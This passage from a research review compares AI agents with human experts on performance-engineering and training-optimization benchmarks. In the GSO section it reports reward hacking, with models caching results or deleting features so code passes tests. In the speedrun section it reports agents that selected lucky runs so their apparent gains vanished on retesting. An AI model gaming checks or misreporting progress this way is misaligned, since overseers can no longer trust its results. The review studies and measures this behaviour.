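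The kernel's lead over cuDNN is small enough that the choice of measurements matters. With NVIDIA's own measurements of the rival kernels, the largest lead is 3.5 percent over cuDNN and 10.5 percent over FlashAttention-4. With the speeds published by FlashAttention-4's developers, those leads are 7.5 and 8.8 percent. On attention without a causal mask, which lets every token use later tokens as well as earlier ones, the kernel matched both rivals on short texts. Chen and colleagues also tested 80 combinations of text length, batch size and masking. Their kernel beat FlashAttention-4 on 74 of them and was 3 percent faster on average across all 80, so the gain extends beyond the cases used in the search.

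The agent then took about 30 minutes to adapt its kernel to grouped-query attention, a variant that stores less data per token. METR's agents had failed at a comparable task a year earlier, though they had a much smaller budget and were adapting someone else's code.

Chen and colleagues don't say what program the search started from, but the agent could read FlashAttention-4's source code. The agent in *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) began with much less. It started from a slow, general attention kernel for Hopper, the H100's generation of chips, and ended with one that was faster than cuDNN in 111 of 145 scenarios. Some of the decisive gains came from changes outside the kernel, such as removing an unnecessary wait that added 38 microseconds to each call.

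### The same loop on a small training run

Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, applies the loop to a training script. The agent edits the script, trains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts text better. By Karpathy's account, the agent kept about 20 of its roughly 700 changes, for a total gain of about 11 percent. That averages about half a percent per accepted change, which is small enough to come from luck, as any gain from a new random seed would.

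Some commenters compared autoresearch with older methods that automatically searched for neural network designs. According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. The loop also works on kernels. *AutoKernel* (2026) has an agent edit a kernel, checks each version in five stages, and then keeps it, reverts it or moves on to another kernel.

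Dozens of people and hundreds of their agents then improved Karpathy's script together in a project called autoresearch@home. Recursive, a company that builds automated research systems, used their best result as its baseline. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that runs many lines of experiments at once, combines the promising ones, and checks whether a gain came from cheating or chance before accepting it. Starting from Karpathy's script, the system reached a loss of 0.9109 bits per byte, compared with the community's 0.9372. Recursive's version trains to the quality of Karpathy's first overnight run about 1.3 times as fast as the community's version.

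The same system cut the NanoGPT speedrun time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, a reduction of under 3 percent on a task where people had been setting records for two years. It also raised the average score on SOL-ExecBench, a set of 235 kernels, from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1.0 is the estimated limit of the hardware. Recursive made these measurements itself. It removed minor cheats from the community's solution before comparing, averaged that solution's loss over ten random seeds, and released its own results for others to inspect.

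### Gains over naive and expert code

A speedup over naive code can be several times larger than the speedup over expert code for the same task. *AdaExplore* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to search for a kernel that adds two tables and normalizes the result. The best kernel was 7.22x as fast as ordinary PyTorch but only 1.75x as fast as an expert's kernel. For a matrix multiplication, the same method's kernel ran at 0.42x the speed of both baselines. PyTorch passes matrix multiplication to an expert-written library, so both baselines were expert code.

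Expert code also varies in how much it can be improved. NVIDIA's agent wrote code that ran up to 4.1x as fast as a widely used open-source library on one newer type of attention. With the same seven-day budget, it cut the running time of NVIDIA's own kernel for another type by only about 5 percent. In shorter searches of about 11 hours, it beat expert code on 60 percent of the test cases for one attention task and 10.5 percent for another. These results fit a pattern in which agents speed up code a lot where experts have spent little time on it, and by a few percent where they have spent months. But a speedup of a few percent on a kernel that runs constantly in a large company can be worth more than a 7x speedup on one that is rarely used.

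Recursive's experiments show how a weak starting point can make a search look better. When its system started from a plain transformer instead of Karpathy's script, it lowered the loss from 1.059 to 0.9344. That beat the community's best result but was worse than the 0.9109 the system reached from Karpathy's script. Recursive adds that the underlying models may have already learned many of the public techniques in training, so the system didn't necessarily rediscover them.

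### What people still supplied

In each case, people chose the problem and wrote or selected the test. An AlphaEvolve user supplies a scoring function and a complete starting program, and marks which parts of the code the system may change. For the data-center rule, Google's engineers first had to express job scheduling as a packing problem and build a simulator from past workloads. METR spent about four engineer-weeks on its study, including repairs to the tasks. TTT-Discover relied on a contest that already had a reliable test and human entries for comparison.

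People also supplied the earlier expert work, although some of it may matter less than expected. When Chen and colleagues removed the agent's library of manuals and existing kernels, its best kernels took 2 percent longer to run on one task and 14 percent longer on another. Neither task was the comparison with FlashAttention-4, and even without the library, a language model has learned from a great deal of published code during training.

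Writing the test can take longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead the system to valid solutions.

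## Agents against human experts on optimization tasks

Many of the searches above ended with a comparison to code that experts had written earlier, under different deadlines and often for other purposes. To learn whether agents are better than people at optimization, researchers have to give both the same task, and the result depends on the conditions.

Giving an agent and a human expert equal time is different from giving them equal budgets, because an hour of the agent's work usually costs much less. The agent can test a dozen versions while the expert is still reading the code. A fair comparison also requires the same starting code and tools. Equal tools have become hard to arrange because many engineers now work with a language model, so a human result may be partly due to an earlier AI system.

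A human record is usually harder to beat when more people have tried to set it. By the bell-curve formula used earlier, the best of nine people should be about 1.49 standard deviations above their group's average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.24.

### RE-Bench

METR met most of these conditions in *RE-Bench* (2024). It collected 71 eight-hour attempts at seven AI research tasks from 61 experts and gave the same tasks to agents built on that year's models. The starting code for each task scored 0, and METR's reference solution scored 1.

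| Task | What the score measures | Performance engineering? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a fast kernel for a running sum | Running time | Yes |
| Speed up a script that fine-tunes a model | Running time | Yes |
| Repair a model with scrambled word representations | Loss | No |
| Predict the best settings for a training run from much smaller runs | Quality of the prediction | No |
| Build a language model without division or exponentials | Loss | No |
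| Train GPT-2 to answer questions | Quality of the answers | No |
| Write a scaffold that solves programming problems in Rust | Problems solved | No |

With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which helps explain their lead at two hours, but people gained more from additional time. However, the 32 hours were split among about four experts working separately, and only the best attempt counted, so part of the human gain came from this selection.

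On the kernel task, however, early models beat all nine experts who attempted it. METR used the same method for all seven tasks, so the results are useful for comparing kinds of work. If the agents also led on the kernel task at eight hours, the experts' lead on the other six tasks must have been larger than the overall average suggests.

Automatic scoring alone does not explain why agents won on the kernel, because a program also scored the other six tasks, including another performance engineering task, the fine-tuning script. The kernel task gave very fast feedback and rewarded detailed knowledge of GPU programming, which language models' training data covers and many machine-learning researchers never need. One task and nine people are too few to tell which of these mattered more.

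### Anthropic's training-code test

Models have improved a great deal since 2024. Anthropic gives each of its new Claude models some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports an average speedup of about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

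The rise from 3x to 52x is a sound comparison between models because the task stays the same. The comparison with people is much looser, because a person reaches 4x in a working day or less and would get further in a week. Reaching 4x takes two doublings of speed. If each further doubling took as long as those did, the person would reach 52x after 11 to 23 hours in total. It would probably take considerably longer, because people tend to find the easy gains first, but only a longer human attempt could show how long. Anthropic also doesn't state how much time or money the models used.

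The figure also does not show how good the final code is. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, contestants had already achieved a 31x speedup when Recursive's system cut the record time by less than 3 percent. The same level of skill could produce a 52x speedup on code that leaves a lot of room for improvement and a 3 percent gain on code that is already heavily optimized.

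Anthropic describes Claude as superhuman at performance engineering. That seems justified for a few hours' work, since code from Mythos Preview runs about 13 times as fast as what a skilled person would produce in that time. Anthropic also includes optimization tasks in its safety evaluations.

### A hiring test that had to be replaced

Anthropic has far more human results from a test it uses to hire performance engineers. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), Tristan Hume describes designing the test and having to redesign it as the models improved. More than 1,000 candidates have taken it since early 2024, and it has helped Anthropic hire dozens of engineers.

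Candidates speed up a program for an imaginary chip that Hume simulates in Python. The chip resembles Google's AI chips in that programmers must manage its fast memory by hand and can pack several instructions into each clock cycle. The program walks through a tree of decisions, a task Hume chose partly because it requires no knowledge of deep learning. The score is the number of simulated clock cycles, so it has no timing noise. Candidates may use AI tools, as they would on the job.

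Test-takers had four hours for the first version of the test. By May 2025, more than half of them would have done better by handing the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every human result within the time limit. Hume found where that model began to struggle and started the second version from that point. The second version had a two-hour limit and depended more on clever ideas than on the amount of code.

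The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped because it had concluded that memory bandwidth made further progress impossible. Most people conclude the same, although there are tricks that get around the limit. When Hume told the model what cycle count was achievable, it found a trick, and after two hours it matched the best human score for that time. That score was itself partly the work of AI, since the person who set it had relied heavily on Claude 4. Hume's hint also gave the model information that a candidate wouldn't have had, though in Anthropic's own scaffold for long runs it later beat the human scores within two hours.

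According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, the published test's starting code takes 147,734 cycles in the first version and 18,532 in the second. Dividing these figures by Hume's cycle counts gives the speedups.

| Result | Cycles | Speedup from the first version's code | Speedup from the second version's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 | 68x | 8.6x |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session (about equal to the best person in two hours) | 1,790 | 83x | 10.4x |
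| Claude Opus 4.5, 2 hours in the scaffold | 1,579 | 94x | 11.7x |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the scaffold | 1,487 | 99x | 12.5x |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved scaffold | 1,363 | 108x | 13.6x |

The 52x figure above is hard to interpret because the same final program counts as a 10x or an 83x speedup depending on the starting code. The table also shows that the gains from extra time shrank quickly, as another nine and a half hours in the scaffold saved only 6 percent of the cycles.

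People did better with more time. The fastest solution submitted without a time limit is well ahead of every Claude result in the table, according to Hume, and the best untimed attempts included small compilers written just for the test. The finding agrees with RE-Bench, but it concerns Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

Hume's attempts to write a third version suggest what kind of task people still do better. He first adapted one of the hardest kernel problems from his own work, which involved rearranging data without causing memory conflicts. Claude Opus 4.5 found a workaround he hadn't considered. When he blocked it and let the model think for longer, the model solved the problem as intended. Engineers on many platforms have written about such conflicts, so he suspects the model had plenty of examples to draw on.

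He then turned to puzzles with a tiny, odd instruction set, in which the aim is to use as few instructions as possible. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the one he tried it on, and colleagues who hadn't worked on the puzzles confirmed that people could outperform it, but the new test is much less like the job. Hume writes that Anthropic's performance engineers now spend more of their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they are correct, and simplifying the code that Claude writes.

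### Real changes to large programs

A kernel or a small training script fits on a few pages, but much performance engineering takes place in programs with hundreds of files, where the engineer first has to find out what is slow. Two benchmarks test this kind of work using changes that developers made to open-source software. Researchers restore the code to its state before each change, give an agent a script that runs slowly, and compare the agent's speedup with the developer's.

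*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 such tasks from ten programs, including NumPy and pandas, two Python libraries for working with data. An agent has three hours for each task and succeeds if its code passes the correctness checks and reaches at least 95 percent of the developer's speedup. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) contains 498 tasks from nine programs. The score for each task is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's, so 1.0 means the two are equal. The overall score is the average across all tasks.

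Both benchmarks compare experts and agents working under different conditions. The expert always gets a perfect score because the researchers kept only changes that had worked. Another expert with three hours and no knowledge of the program would probably do much worse. The original developers also had to keep their code readable for colleagues, which neither score measures. Other differences favor the agent. It is given a script that points to the slow operation, which the developer may have had to notice first. The developers' changes are also public, so a model may have been trained on the answer. Shetty and colleagues argued in 2025 that low scores made this unlikely, but scores have since risen, which weakens their argument.

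When GSO launched, every model tested solved less than 5 percent of the benchmark's tasks with one attempt per task. By July 2026, Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1 percent. The table lists the GSO scores alongside Ma and colleagues' published results.

| Model | GSO: at least 95% of the expert's speedup | SWE-fficiency: faster than the expert | SWE-fficiency: overall score |
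|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0% | 46% | 0.157 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.3% | 37% | 0.106 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.2% | 33% | 0.116 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 47% | 0.102 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 43% | 0.225 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.2% | 52% | 0.148 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 40.2% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.1% | – | – |

GSO has about a hundred tasks, so a score near 40 percent has a standard error of about 5 points. That is too large to reliably separate the top two models, but the benchmark does show a large improvement in little more than a year.

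Some of the successes may be cheating. In *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 compare each attempt with the expert's change and judge whether the attempt was a genuine improvement. On average, 30 percent of a model's attempts were hacks, such as storing the results of earlier calls or deleting features, and 18 percent were hacks that passed the correctness tests. The models did this even though the standard prompt, reproduced on Epoch AI's *GSO* page, included an instruction not to tailor changes to the particular inputs. Most hacks weren't fast enough to count as successes, but Shetty and Jain still found hacks in 1 to 5 percent of attempts at the 95 percent threshold. If that rate applied to Claude Opus 4.7, its score without hacks would be roughly 39 to 43 percent.

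### How an agent can beat the expert half the time and score 0.15

The SWE-fficiency columns seem to contradict each other. GPT-5.2 wrote faster code than the expert on 52 percent of the tasks, yet its overall score is 0.148. The reason is that Ma and colleagues use a harmonic mean:

score = number of tasks / sum of (1 / ratio)

Here each ratio is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. If the agent's change breaks the program's tests, it counts as no speedup, so the ratio is 1 divided by the expert's speedup, with a minimum of 0.001. If an agent exactly matches the expert on 497 tasks and fails on one where the expert made the code more than a thousand times faster, the sum of the reciprocals is 497 + 1,000, and the score is 498/1,497, or 0.33. This can happen because the largest expert speedup in the set is about 249,000x.

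Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0.225 therefore means that if every script took equally long with the expert's code, the whole set would take 4.4 times as long with the agent's. It doesn't mean that the model usually gets a quarter of the expert's speedup. The measure is reasonable because developers care most about the slowest parts, but a few missed opportunities largely determine the score. The only higher score is 0.348, which MiniMax reported for its own M3 model and LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page lists as unverified.

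Ma and colleagues found that agents matched experts on short-running scripts and on tasks where the expert's speedup was small, but fell behind on long-running scripts and where the speedup was large. More than 68 percent of the experts' gains came from functions that the agent never edited, although it often worked in the right file. The length of the expert's change made little difference to how well agents did, so the harder part seems to be deciding where to change the code. Agents also stopped early, typically using less than half of the 100 allowed actions when they fell short of the expert.

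In one pandas task, the expert made the operation 20.5 times as fast by avoiding a slow data conversion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made it 2.3 times as fast by adding a shortcut that worked only when no values were missing.

Agents were also weak at low-level code in 2025. Given ten attempts per task, OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded on 21 percent of the GSO tasks that needed only Python and on 4 percent of those that needed a language such as C. In one task it read NumPy's C code but tried to override the function from Python instead of editing the C. But agents sometimes beat the developer with a better idea. In a task that involved reading image files, o4-mini rewrote the code to read only the information it needed instead of decompressing every frame, while the developer had only added a simple check.

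Extra attempts helped o4-mini more than extra steps. It succeeded on 8.8 percent of the GSO tasks with eight attempts of 50 steps each, compared with 2.0 percent with one attempt of 400 steps.

### The same agents against weaker and stronger expert code

As in the long searches, an agent's lead depends on how much work the expert put in. Huang, Du and colleagues measured this in *KernelShift* (2026) by giving agents the same tools and the same budget of 40 tool calls on kernels from four sources. The kernels run on Arm processors, general-purpose chips rather than GPUs. Agents start from simple C++ code and don't see the exact input sizes the benchmark will use to time their code. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

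| Source of the expert code | Kernels | Agent's mean speed relative to the expert's code | Kernels on which the agent was faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ncnn, a general library for neural networks | 23 | 2.57x | 96% |
| llama.cpp, a program for running language models | 26 | 1.78x | 73% |
| SIMD Loops, a collection of loops from Arm | 24 | 1.56x | 96% |
| KleidiAI, Arm's hand-tuned kernels | 6 | 0.70x | 33% |

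The agent easily beat widely used libraries but lost to KleidiAI, the code that the chip's designer had tuned by hand. Six kernels are a small sample, but none of the other 13 combinations of model and scaffold did better against KleidiAI. The agents' final kernels were also far slower than the expert ones on Arm's newer matrix instructions, which require a different way of programming. That fits Hume's experience with his unusual instruction set.

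A lack of ideas also limits agents on GPU kernels. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, on a selection of 26 tasks in which the expert had changed the algorithm or the movement of data. The models had up to 350 turns per task. When they received a written explanation of the expert's design, without the code, their average performance score rose by a third, from 1.46 to 1.95. Their code still left out parts of the design. A language model that judged how fully the code implemented the design gave an average score of 70 out of 100, up from 57 without the explanation.

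Agents built specifically for kernels reportedly do better. *FastKernels* (2026) describes a contest that scored entries against the expert kernels in FlashInfer, a library for running language models. The developers of one agent, AKO, report that it beat those kernels in 9 of 10 families of operations. Searches that run for days, such as NVIDIA's, have also produced attention kernels that outperform the previous best by a few percent.

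Current agents outperform nearly all human engineers at a few hours' work on a self-contained program with a clear score, and they can improve ordinary library code even with small budgets. To beat code that specialists have tuned for months, they need long searches or purpose-built scaffolds, and they don't always succeed. The evidence still favors people on unfamiliar instruction sets and on large programs where the main gain is hard to locate. People may also keep their lead when they have unlimited time, but the best evidence for that is a comparison with Claude Opus 4.5, and that comparison needs repeating with newer models because agents have been improving quickly.

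## Shallow and deep improvements

Replacing a slow loop with a library call is a shallow improvement, because it applies a known technique. Inventing a new optimizer may save just as much time, but it is a deep improvement, because it needs a new idea or a non-obvious transfer from another field. An agent that finds only shallow improvements could do very well for a few hours or days and then run out of them. That would explain why experts regained their lead in RE-Bench and in Hume's hiring test when they had more time.

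### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare the possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. The agent is a robot that picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. A person picks more slowly but can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left on the tree is

λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

where λ is the share of all apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on human and agent work, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which that spending finds unpicked apples. The left-hand term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the right-hand term counts the high ones, which only people can pick.

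Suppose the agent can reach 40 percent of the apples (λ = 0.4), and that r_A is 0.5 and r_H is 0.05 per $1,000 spent.

| Amount spent | Apples left by an agent working alone | Apples left by a person working alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 84% | 95% |
| $5,000 | 63% | 78% |
| $10,100 | 60% | 60% |
| $20,000 | 60% | 37% |

The agent leads at first, but the person overtakes it at about $10,100. A second agent also adds less than a second person would. One agent with $5,000 finds as much as a person would with $9,150. A second agent with another $5,000 raises the total only to what a person would find with $10,130, because the first has already found most of the shallow improvements. Two people with $5,000 each find as much as one person with $10,000.

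The cheapest plan is to pay for agents until another dollar would find equally many apples either way, and then pay for people. Agent spending should stop at

(1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)]

which is about $3,580 in the example. By then a third of the apples are gone, and picking them by hand would have cost $8,110. After the switch, each dollar of human work removes the same fraction of the remaining apples as before. The agent has therefore given people a head start without making them any faster.

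A new AI model with a longer reach provides another head start. If the reach, λ, rises from 0.4 to 0.6, agents can pick another fifth of the original apples, less any that people have already taken, before their returns diminish again. Most economic models of AI research instead predict a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to be hard to tell apart in practice, because developers release models often and people's discoveries give agents new opportunities.

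They also work out when agents could keep improving without human help. If each extra point of reach brings f more points of apples within range, and picking one point of apples raises the next model's reach by β points, then progress sustains itself only if f × β is greater than 1. Nobody has measured f or β, but if they were 0.5 and 1.5, each rise in reach would be three quarters of the previous one and progress would die out.

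Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one place that agents in March 2026 could match about a week of a professional's work on a heavily optimized algorithm, and in another place around a month. They describe the longer estimate as a very loose reading of the evidence.

### Objections to the model

The low-hanging-fruit model defines a shallow improvement as one that an agent can find. Any slowdown therefore seems to confirm the model, since one can always say afterwards that the agent had already found all the shallow improvements. To test the model, researchers have to compare agents and people at several budgets, or judge how deep an idea is without considering who found it.

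The sharp limit at λ is also doubtful, because an agent might find deep improvements slowly rather than never. If its rate for deep improvements were 0.01 per $1,000 instead of zero, people would still be five times as cost-effective at finding them, but a fivefold fall in the price of agent work would remove that advantage. In the original model, cheaper agents only reach the same limit sooner.

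Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge other simplifications in the model. It treats each discovery as independent of earlier ones, whereas people can direct their search toward promising areas. It also leaves out people working with an agent, who may do better than either alone, and the computation needed for experiments, which could limit people and agents alike.

The model's forecast of fading returns applies only while λ is below 1. If agents could reach the whole tree, the right-hand term would disappear from their side of the comparison, and people would no longer overtake them. Fading returns today are therefore weak evidence about what would happen after full automation. Current experiments can't easily settle the argument either, because they all use agents that can't yet replace researchers completely.

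### The record of the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, lets us judge depth separately because every record comes with its code and a description of the idea. The 31x speedup came from 77 records by 36 contributors, and METR sorted the ideas in those records by depth.

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Simple use of a library, or tuning | Upgrading PyTorch |
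| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the batch size in three phases |
| Deep | A novel idea or non-obvious transfer | Adding a learned signal for each pair of neighboring tokens |
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | Muon |

Muon, introduced in October 2024, changes how training adjusts the model's weight matrices. An adjustment usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones, and Muon makes them all about equally strong. It does this by repeatedly applying a polynomial to the whole matrix, which requires only matrix multiplications, the operation that GPUs perform fastest. In the baseline code that appears in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, each pass changes a direction of strength s to

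2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵

A direction of strength 1 stays at 1. One of strength 0.1 grows to 0.20, 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and then 1.00 over five passes, matching the first. According to Cunningham and Shetty, Muon cut the speedrun time by 21 percent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and PyTorch now includes it as a standard optimizer.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Hiverge's agent sped up communication between chips and changed how some layers connect. Locus, from the company Intology, fused the steps of the loss calculation into one kernel, and Aster improved a kernel's memory access. Station raised the minimum learning rate and had training begin with shorter texts. Cunningham and Shetty put the gain from Hiverge's changes at about 1.2 percent and the gain from Locus's at about 0.9 percent.

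METR rates all four of the agents' records as shallow or moderate, and all of them import or adapt existing ideas. This is weak evidence of a limit on agents, because people invented the core idea of only about a third of the records after the first 20. Four random records from that period would include no invented idea about one time in five. METR finds the agents' records similar to recent human ones. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Nobody outside the teams knows how much human direction the agents received, what the runs cost, or how many attempts failed.

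### How far shallow improvements go

The same record suggests that shallow work matters a great deal. Shallow and moderate changes together account for about 21x of the 31x speedup, which leaves only about 1.5x for everything deeper. If agents could supply most of that 21x, they would produce most of the speedup without an original idea. Human contestants also rely on such changes. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, some of the strongest results in Parameter Golf, an OpenAI training contest in which many entrants used agents, came from careful tuning of existing components. One entry combined earlier contestants' successes.

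But many of the shallow changes relied on deep work done elsewhere. Switching to FlexAttention, PyTorch's tool for writing different kinds of attention, took little effort and gave a 30 percent speedup, because PyTorch's developers had already done the hard part. By METR's count, ideas imported directly gave a 6.7x speedup, adapted ideas 3.0x, and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6x. Contestants did most of the importing in the first 20 records, when they were catching up with published research. A developer already at the frontier has fewer results to import, so the early part of the speedrun probably overstates how much that developer could gain from shallow work.

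The 1.6x for invented ideas may also understate their value. Multiplying separate gains treats them as independent, but some later gains came from tuning Muon and would not have been possible without it. Muon has also been useful in far larger models, while a setting chosen for a 124-million-parameter model may not help with any other model.

Much of this work changes how the model learns, so it isn't performance engineering in the strict sense. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists ten machine-learning changes that together saved roughly 19 seconds and six engineering changes that saved about 9. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that training times fell over the whole contest mostly because training took fewer operations, and that other gains were minor. The speedrun therefore tests whether agents can improve a training method as well as make a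 given method run faster.

### Where people overtake agents

Three months after the apple-picking note, METR (2026) used the speedrun to estimate the budget at which people overtake agents, which it calls the expenditure horizon. It first estimated the cost of human progress from interviews with two prolific contributors, which suggested that each 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time goes into ideas that fail, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.

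METR then started six agents from record 78, which trained the model in 85.56 seconds. People overtook them at budgets between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final code, because the two agents had only selected lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thinks only about 70 percent of the best agents' changes would satisfy the contest's maintainer.

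At $150 an hour, $3,000 pays for 20 hours of human work, enough for an improvement of about 1.2 percent. Those 20 hours are half a working week, less than either of Cunningham and Shetty's estimates. But the starting code already contained the four agent records, and the apple-picking model predicts that earlier agent work, unlike earlier human work, shortens the horizon. The comparison may also favor people, because the human cost is for labor, while experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs. METR considers its setup inefficient but doubts that cheaper experiments would change the horizon much, because the agents' progress had flattened.

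The estimate of how long humans take is the least certain part. If each 1 percent improvement actually took them much longer, the agents' time horizons would be longer. The ranking of the models would probably stay the same, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 would still have achieved nothing.

### Later attempts on the speedrun

Agents have continued to set records. Recursive's time of 77.5 seconds in June 2026 brought the total speedup since 2024 to nearly 35x. By August, METR had counted five contributions credited to AI, which together accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.

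A separate track of the contest fixes the model and the data, and contestants change only the optimizer and related settings to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 training runs on this track in two weeks. Claude reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, ahead of the human record of 2,990. Its recipe relied on Contra-Muon, a variant of the Muon optimizer that a human contestant had just published.

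The company, which develops research agents, also ran a version in which every idea had to pass a novelty check, and neither agent could improve on the baseline. In the other runs, the agents needed new human records to keep advancing, as the apple-picking model predicts if each human idea puts more improvements within an agent's reach. The agents also made mistakes that a careful researcher would avoid. For example, they sometimes tested a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, so they may have rejected good ideas.

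In August Prime Intellect reported 153 runs by 18 newer and older models, this time without internet access. Claude Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, closing 82 percent of the gap to a claimed human record of 2,600. It saved 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next seven to eight days, so its progress slowed but didn't stop. With the same scaffold, Kimi K2.7 closed 7 percent of the gap and its successor, Kimi K3, closed 46 percent, though K3's run was about three times as long. This jump between model generations fits the apple-picking model.

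None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models had similar ideas, and the better ones stood out for how they experimented. They retested failed changes after the recipe changed, and they removed parts that no longer helped. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that each made training worse alone but improved it together. This skill is hard to place on a scale from shallow to deep, since a patient experimenter can get a large gain from well-known ideas.

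Prime Intellect can't tell whether the lack of novelty comes from the contest or from a limit on the models' abilities. A contest that rewards every small reduction encourages tuning, and contestants who tune well have little reason to risk days on an untried method. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of many of the winning techniques.

Intology's *NanoGPT-Bench* found that coding agents recovered only 9.3 percent of human progress. They spent most of their computation on tuning settings and often avoided implementing algorithmic changes even after reasoning about them. The result isn't comparable with Fable 5's 82 percent, because these agents had about 2.7 days to match five months of human work, while Fable 5 worked for almost nine days on a different track.

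### Public discoveries in three fields

If agents had greatly sped up optimization as a whole, the pace of new public records should have risen. In August 2026 METR looked for such changes in three fields. It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear acceleration in optimization.

Reported vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by August 5, 2026. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of those. In mathematics, AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Monthly preprints in combinatorics doubled between January and July, but METR doesn't treat the number of papers as a measure of discovery.

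METR tracked seven series of optimization results, including two contests to train a model quickly (the NanoGPT speedrun and one for an image classifier), the strength of the chess program Stockfish, and the speed of a commercial solver for planning problems. Only the two training contests had records credited to AI. Hiverge's agent cut the image-classifier record by about 23 percent, which isn't unusually large for that contest. The NanoGPT speedrun has advanced steadily since September 2025, after eight slow months. Some of that progress could be due to AI help that contestants didn't report.

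Optimization is easy to verify, so the lack of acceleration is hard to reconcile with the view that easy verification alone produces fast progress. METR calls it something of a puzzle and suggests that people may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on using it for optimization, or that language models may be better suited to finding vulnerabilities.

The measures may explain part of the difference. A minor vulnerability adds as much to the count as a serious one, whereas a 0.5 percent speedup barely changes a contest record. Agents that make many small discoveries would therefore look much more productive in security than in optimization. According to figures from the security firm VulnCheck, quoted by METR, reported vulnerabilities rose 45 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to exploit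 rose only 10 percent. Attacks often come months after disclosure, so the gap may narrow.

The seven series also provide little evidence about problems on which nobody has seriously used agents. One series tracks the theoretical number of operations needed to multiply very large matrices, and humans have proved every advance so far. METR had agents collect and analyze the data, and warns that mistakes probably remain.

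METR's main caveat is that AI developers may be finding improvements faster and faster without disclosing them. Developers have announced many efficiency gains found with their own AI tools, such as AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication, but these concern internal systems and don't appear in any of the seven series. OpenAI reported that work by GPT-5.6 Sol had made its models generate text more than 15 percent more efficiently. Anthropic has limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps develop frontier language models, so outside contestants may be working with less capable agents than the company's own staff.

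## Agents on open-ended research tasks

In every task covered so far, a program could score each attempt, and most agents were only asked to raise that score. In much of AI research, people have to decide what to measure and whether a result means anything. Researchers have begun to test agents on such work. In some studies, people chose the problem and how to score it, and left only the method to the agent. In others, experts judged a finished paper.

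### A weak model as teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. To study this, researchers let a weak model label training examples, then train a stronger model on those partly wrong labels. A method's score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here the student is the strong model trained with the method, the teacher is the weak model, and the ceiling is the strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60 percent of the time, the ceiling 80 percent and the student 75 percent, the PGR would be 0.75.

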